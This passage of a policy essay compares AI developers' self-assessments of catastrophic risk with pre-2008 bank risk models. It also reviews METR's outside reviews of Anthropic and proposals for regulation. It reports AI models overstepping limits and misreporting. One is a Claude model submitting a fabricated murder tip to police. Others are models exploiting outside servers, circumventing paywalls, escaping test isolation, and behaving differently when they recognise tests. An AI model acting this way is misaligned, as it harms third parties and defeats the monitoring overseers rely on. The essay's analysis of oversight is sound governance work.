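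Northern Rock's directors listed liquidity risk but left out the scenario that ruined the bank. Anthropic's case is similar on a much smaller scale. The company listed misalignment as a risk but had not made sure that its tests were cut off from the outside world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the remedy, a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test or use an unexpected internet connection before the action runs.

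None of this shows that the company has overlooked a catastrophic risk. Outsiders could identify the gap in Northern Rock's scenarios only because the bank failed, and no AI model has caused a comparable disaster.

### An invented murder tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The account is a useful test of how well a developer detects its own problems because the dates of one case are public.

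On 18 July Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

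The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records. It had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". California's 15-day reporting deadline would probably not have applied, since it covers only critical safety incidents.

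In other cases, Claude exploited software flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data that a site charged for. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle to its task instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal. It notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House, began changing its training, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

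Anthropic found and published these cases itself, which counts in its favour. But the false tip was an unsubtle action by one of its smaller models, and the company took weeks to report it. In September, its search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing as serious as the four break-ins. The tip doesn't contradict that finding, because it is less serious than a break-in, but the search was designed to find break-ins and is weak evidence about other kinds of unwanted behaviour.

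Slow detection matters because Anthropic relies on monitoring to argue that the risk from misalignment is low. It reasons that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious damage inside the company, and that monitors would probably catch at least one. If monitors had a 30% chance of catching each of ten independent attempts, they would have a 97% chance of catching at least one. But if the model made all ten attempts where there was no monitoring, they would catch none.

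Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, and its first search for break-ins missed an entire set of tests. Northern Rock made the same kind of mistake when it counted its many funding markets as separate protections, although they could all close at the same time.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In an August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" as of 15 July, up from "very low". METR published a review of that part of the report on 20 October.

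Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They based it only on the internal version of the report, which included material withheld from the public, and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had the right to cut any part of the review or veto it entirely, but made no cuts. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made small wording changes and clarifications but did not change its conclusions.

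Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

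Imaginary figures show how METR could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has harmful aims, and a 1% chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The overall risk is 0.2%. If a later model's greater skill raises the 1% to 20%, the overall risk becomes 4%, even though the chance of harmful aims has not changed. An assessment that depends on a model's limited ability must therefore be repeated as models improve. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time METR's review appeared.

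The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a related doubt about the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. If a company had released a deceptive model while wrongly believing that it had checked enough, its system card might look much the same. The writer did not think Opus 4 was dangerous, but said that very little of this confidence came from the card.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that the field has no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but models may score well only because training taught them to do well on those tests. RBS's trading model had also passed its checks before August 2007, but it had been checked only against calm market days.

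### Has a low rating encouraged more risk?

Northern Rock's directors cited the approval of its models when they announced a higher dividend. There is no comparable public example of Anthropic citing a low risk rating as its reason for taking a new risk.

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports cannot have started the recent acceleration in its AI development, though the company's pace might look like one of the banks' weaknesses. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as in the previous year, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. METR's data show the acceleration beginning in late 2025, before Anthropic published either report.

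A developer might treat a favourable assessment as permission to go faster, but this has not been shown, and some evidence counts against it. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that after the summer's incidents they slowed one stage of training to improve safety. Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating when it could have left it unchanged.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires AI to roughly double the pace of progress. In the public version of its August report, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a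 factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of Anthropic's pace in October. Most of METR's team thought the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

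Whether such a figure crosses the threshold depends on how much of the increase AI caused. METR subjectively estimated this share at roughly 80%. If the pace had exactly doubled, that share would give a factor of about 1.8, just under the threshold. If the pace had tripled, the factor would be 2.6. However, the factor would be higher if measured against research with no AI at all, because researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025.

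Other measures are even less helpful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but personal productivity is a poor guide to the pace of progress. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best tests for this risk are saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. As a result, the company has to rely more on judgement just as its models approach the threshold.

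Between its February and August reports, Anthropic also revised the thresholds it was judging against for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. RBS's 96% confidence level stood out because other banks used the same scale and chose higher figures. Each AI developer writes its own thresholds in its own terms, so an unusually lenient one is much harder to spot.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for dropping its 2023 promise to stop. He also objected that its separate legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

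### Six evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea regardless of what its competitors did.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were receiving almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. By comparison, the FSA had fewer than six people supervising RBS in October 2007, and the SEC assigned three to monitor each investment bank.

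The comparison with bank supervisors is weaker on independence and power. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

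Those ties are a good reason to want other reviewers as well, but they haven't stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public several times. METR's lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. METR can only publish its findings, while the FSA had the power to demand more capital from RBS, even though it used that power timidly.

METR is also limited in what it can publish. To estimate the pace of Anthropic's AI R&D, METR had access from 12 August to 29 October to scores for unreleased models, internal training data and the researchers who could explain them. This was more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)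 discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Safety is a serious reason for such cuts, because details of how to build AI faster could increase the danger. But those details are also commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell whether a particular cut was made for safety or for commercial advantage. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

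Earlier work suggests that secrecy depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assessed the risk that AI agents might operate out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report was about dangerous behaviour, whereas the November estimate was about how quickly Anthropic could improve its products.

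An outside reviewer can improve a company's own work even if it has no power over the company. Anthropic found the January break-in because it was preparing transcripts for METR to read.

### Which way do the errors lean?

Several of Anthropic's known errors and choices of wording made its position look better. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic left out its doubt about whether it had passed a factor of two. Its February report included a staff survey about what its models could do, in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) pointed this out in May and also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. On the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

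In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later revised this account, and its September assessment called the models' actions misaligned. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better but argued that some mistakes are inevitable.

Amodei also pointed to decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, blocking a large amount of biology work and supporting California's SB 53. The August report is further evidence that Anthropic was not simply concealing problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses some of the August report's more alarming admissions, including that AI agents had at one point run with access to sensitive resources but without monitoring or restrictions, and that Anthropic had directly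 trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A company that wanted only to reassure its readers would have had little reason to include these admissions.

The evidence of bias is stronger for banks than for AI developers because researchers could compare several banks' estimates of the same borrower's risk and check whether the banks short of capital gave the lowest ones. A similar test for AI would need several assessors to rate the same model, some with a financial stake in its release and some without. METR's reviews are a start, but a handful of judgements from one reviewer are too few to separate bias from ordinary error.

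A developer under commercial pressure could also shorten its tests or fail to follow its own framework. Anthropic has disclosed tests that went wrong, but its disclosures do not show that it rushed any of them to meet a release date. The gap in the bioweapon classifiers is firmer evidence that Anthropic failed to follow its framework, although nothing suggests that it left them off to save money or speed up a release.

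## Where does the comparison break down, and which banking checks could carry over?

Banks could check most of their estimates against past losses, and capital protected depositors when the estimates were wrong. AI developers have neither advantage for catastrophic harm, so the case for relying on their own assessments is weaker than it was for banks. But outsiders can test an AI model much more directly than a loan book.

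Four banking checks could carry over in some form. Fixed minimum safeguards and outside validation are the most practical now. Exercises set by an authority would be better at testing a company's defences than at testing its models' abilities. A power to restrict a model while doubts remain would do the most to make the other checks effective, but mistakes in using it would also do the most harm.

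### No loss record and no common unit

A bank that estimated a 1% probability of default for a group of borrowers found out within a year how many had defaulted. Researchers later used such records to test banks' estimates for bias. No AI model has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check an estimate of that risk in the same way. This makes an overoptimistic developer harder to correct, but a regulator's own estimate would be just as hard to check.

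Banks also measured their risks in money, so a supervisor could add pension risk to trading risk and compare the total with the bank's capital. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the break-ins, readers could not tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adds that an AI model's abilities have no equivalent of a balance sheet. A bank's assets must equal its funding, so an auditor who finds £100m of assets and £90m of funding knows that something is missing. An AI developer has no matching total that would reveal an ability it has overlooked.

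The contrast is smaller for the losses that mattered most. Banks had plenty of data on ordinary bad debts but very little on extreme losses, and their models failed on the extreme ones. Developers also have plenty of data on small failures, including the hundreds of millions of transcripts that Anthropic searched. Like the banks, they must estimate the risk of a rare disaster from frequent minor events, but they lack the centuries of financial history that showed how wrong the banks were.

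### Nothing to absorb the harm

Capital can absorb a loss from any source, including risks the bank misjudged or a trading desk that nobody was watching. An AI developer's defences are more specific. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about viruses does not stop a thief from copying the model. Insurance could compensate some victims of a catastrophe but could not undo it.

A central bank can also lend to a bank that has run out of cash, as the Bank of England did for Northern Rock. Mehta points out that no authority has a comparable remedy if a misaligned AI system spreads. Mistakes in an AI assessment could therefore do more lasting damage, and more of the protection has to be in place before anyone uses the model.

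Some differences make a regulator's job easier. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within days, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while a bank cannot call in 25-year mortgages. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer lets people download it. A regulator can also speak more freely about AI models. A public warning about a bank can start the run that the supervisor fears, but one about a model usually only drives away the developer's customers, unless it shows attackers how to exploit a fault.

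Slow checks of any kind work less well for AI developers than for banks, because AI developers release new models so often. The FSA took about a year to approve a bank's models, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. US guidance requires banks to have their models independently validated, but *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that the guidance assumes a validated model will stay stable between reviews. An assessment of an AI developer can be out of date within three months, whether the developer or an outsider made it.

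### Models that recognise a test

An outsider with access to an AI model can run it thousands of times, changing one detail of a task to see how the model's behaviour changes. Bank supervisors could not run a similar experiment by putting a bank's mortgages through a housing slump and counting the defaults. But an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Although bankers also sometimes made things look better for their supervisors, their borrowers defaulted at the same rate whether or not a supervisor was watching.

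*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also compared model families from three companies, and the newest model in each family did best.

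A model that can spot a test may still behave normally in it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. Some results suggest that tests make models look safer than they are. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it was less likely to say it was being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

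*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on one task. When a line was added telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite problem. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026)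 reports that when Knecht and colleagues edited downloadable models' reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, the models' answers changed slightly at most.

An assessor therefore cannot simply discount every good result. For Mythos 5.2, outsiders do not know which way to adjust the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the choices changed, or whether they became safer.

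Some assessors have declined to draw a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that would not judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason. Declining to conclude is honest, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do about the model.

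A more promising answer is to compare tests with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do routinely. But only the developer has the records of real use, so an outsider needs access to those records as well as to the model.

### Who knows the system best?

Developers have good reasons to assess their own models. They have unrestricted access, employ many of the leading safety researchers, and can find faults that outsiders would miss, as Anthropic did with its bioweapon classifiers. Tests written by outsiders also go out of date quickly. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A law that named those tasks as the official test would already have needed rewriting.

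In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) based a proposal for regulation partly on this argument. They distinguished rules, such as a speed limit of 70 mph, from principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule is easier to enforce, but whoever writes it must know which behaviour is safe. Schuett and colleagues thought nobody yet knew this for most frontier AI safety practices, and that a regulator could judge a developer's methods much more easily than prescribe them. They recommended starting mostly with principles and adding rules as good practice emerged.

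They assumed that market pressure leads developers to spend too little on safety, so regulators would need to obtain information, correct bad practice and perhaps work permanently in developers' offices. The EU has since come fairly close to this design, but California and New York gave nobody the power to reject a developer's framework.

Banks made the same case for self-assessment before Basel II, and much of it was true. They knew their borrowers better than supervisors did, and the old risk weights were crude. But knowing more did not stop banks that were short of capital from reporting less risk. Schuett and colleagues cite Britain's duty on financial firms to treat customers fairly as an example of principles-based regulation. The FSA's campaign for that duty drew the regulator's attention away from the soundness of banks.

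The banking record therefore supports their call for close oversight more strongly than their call for flexibility. A developer's knowledge is a good reason to have it write the assessment, but not to let it make the final decision. A rule can also be useful without keeping up with the technology, as the leverage limit on banks shows.

### Three scores modelled on Basel III

Mehta would borrow from banking more directly. "Macro-prudential" rules protect the financial system as a whole rather than individual banks. Mehta's proposal is similarly meant to catch dangers that build up at several AI developers at once. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models, just as a fall in bond prices hit every bank that owned the bonds. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which outsiders see least.

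Developers would report to a government body, which would tie the required safeguards to three scores:

| Score | What it estimates | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | How much harm a misaligned model could do | Training compute × autonomy × reach, with the last two between 0 and 1 |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | How thoroughly experts have tested the model | Hours of testing, weighted for the testers' independence, ability and access |
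| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure | Results of a standing set of tests, from 0 to 1 |

A model with more potential for harm, or with weaker test results, would need more isolation, more audits or a slower release. Requirements would also tighten when models across the industry were improving quickly.

A developer that lowered its estimate of a model's autonomy from 0.8 to 0.4 would halve the first score without changing the model. Mehta expects such gaming and compares it with banks' treatment of risk weights. One remedy is a standard table for assigning the factors, which would let a regulator publish the standard score beside the developer's own. If the standard score also set a 72.5% floor, like Basel III's output floor, the developer could not reduce the autonomy factor below the equivalent of 0.58, which is 72.5% of 0.8.

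The first score has two weaknesses that a standard table would not fix. Mehta measures autonomy against the most autonomous system in the industry, which always scores 1, so that factor would not rise if every company's models became more autonomous together. The FSA had the same problem when it judged RBS's capital by comparing it with other banks. The score also depends on knowing what a model can reach. Mehta sets a small minimum so that an isolated model does not count as harmless. But Anthropic believed the models in its hacking tests were isolated when they were actually connected to the internet, so it could have reported a low score in good faith.

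Mehta himself raises the most serious objection, that the scores are "estimates layered on estimates" and might give false assurance. He proposes testing them in a voluntary pilot and correcting them before relying on them. That is sensible, provided the pilot can lead to a score being dropped. For now, the scores could help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but they cannot establish how much protection is enough.

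### Fixed minimum safeguards

No regulator can yet set a minimum level of safety the way Basel sets one for capital, because nobody can measure safety. But a regulator could require particular precautions whatever a developer's tests show. It could require someone other than the builder of a hacking test to confirm that the test is cut off from the internet. It could also require developers to run bioweapon classifiers on all conversations, including those with contractors, and to monitor every AI agent with access to sensitive systems. Anthropic has disclosed a failure in each of these areas, and an inspector could check all three precautions without judging a model's intentions.

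The main drawback of legal requirements is lost flexibility. A law that fixed how much a classifier must block could have delayed Anthropic's decision to stop blocking so much harmless biology research. A law that required developers to run the classifier but let them choose its exact settings would preserve much of that flexibility, but it would also let them weaken the classifier. Small companies would also find the fixed costs harder to bear, so the rules would need a size threshold, as California's law has.

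This check is feasible now because it needs inspectors rather than new science. But it covers only dangers the people who wrote the rules have thought of.

### Scenarios written by an authority

A regulator could put every developer through the same emergency exercise and watch how each responds. Mehta's suggested scenarios are an employee trying to steal a model, an attack on the software used in training, and a sudden rise in abilities at several companies. Officials would measure how long a company took to recognise the problem and how long an intruder stayed inside, and would judge how fully the company disclosed it. Anthropic's delay in telling the police about the false tip suggests that officials would find something to improve.

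These exercises are practical because they test people and procedures, so it matters less whether a model can recognise a test. They would take some of security staff's time and require officials who could write realistic attacks, but they need not delay a release.

Common tests of dangerous abilities are harder because the authority must keep them secret, or developers can train models to pass them, and must replace them as models improve. The results are also harder to use. The American bank tests of 2009 produced a sum that each weak bank had to raise, while an AI exercise would produce a list of faults and a judgement about which ones must delay a release. A single official scenario can also mislead everyone, as the Federal Reserve's did when it left out rising interest rates. Using several varied scenarios would reduce that danger at extra cost.

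### Independent validation with full access

How much outsiders can learn depends on what they are allowed to see. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model remotely and could see its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked from remote access and some information from the company. It referred readers to its separate assessment of Anthropic's research, which drew on much more internal information. METR was unpaid in both cases, and Anthropic could edit the summaries before METR approved the final text.

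Mehta's testing score weights each hour of testing by the tester's level of access. An hour with full access to a model's internals counts as one hour, and an hour of basic remote testing counts as 0.2, so 100 hours with full access count as much as 500 hours of basic remote testing. Mehta chose these weights as illustrations rather than measuring them, but METR's experience supports the principle that testing is more useful with greater access.

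Anthropic's arrangement with six METR staff suggests that full access is feasible at one company. Extending it to every frontier developer would be harder, because few people have the skills, and many of those who do have worked for the companies or have friends there. Each extra person with access also slightly raises the risk that someone steals a model or a trade secret, though vetting and company-controlled computers reduce that risk.

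Independent validation would cost little compared with developing a frontier model. A levy on developers could pay for it, and a regulator could choose the validators so that none depended on a client's goodwill. The validators would also need control over what they published, or at least a regulator who could read what the company had removed. The work would have to be continuous because models change so quickly. The ECB's review of bank models took five years, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

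### Consequences while doubts remain

A regulator that must prove a model dangerous before acting will usually act late, because the evidence is uncertain. The FSA set interim capital guidance for RBS without waiting for a satisfactory ICAAP, although it set the figure too low. An AI regulator could similarly limit a model to approved users, or require closer monitoring of its use inside the company, until the developer had resolved a specific doubt.

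*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes that developers get permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it, modeled on the American system for certifying aircraft. By 2024, US commercial aviation had recorded only two deaths since 2010. But aircraft certifiers have physical tests that reliably show whether a part is safe. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable tests for AI models among the main obstacles, along with the difficulty of listing every requirement and the chance that a company would secretly use an unapproved model internally.

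Suppose a month's delay costs a developer and its customers $500 million and would remove a risk of $1 trillion in harm. If the chance of that harm is one in 1,000, the delay avoids an expected loss of $1 billion and is worthwhile. If the chance is one in 10,000, it avoids an expected loss of only $100 million, which is less than the delay costs. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, so the decision depends largely on whether the developer must show that the model is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous.

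Such a power is legally simple to design but politically difficult to create. The European Commission already has part of it. Mehta notes that in the United States, neither of the two agencies in the proposal can enforce safety requirements or compel developers to report incidents. Mehta also warns that a government could use the power to punish companies it dislikes or to force companies to help its intelligence services. To limit such abuse, Mehta recommends court review and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

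A time limit on each restriction would keep a regulator from blocking a model indefinitely, but a short limit could make the power to restrict models useless. The 1938 American drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. The voluntary American scheme for AI models allows the government up to 30 days.
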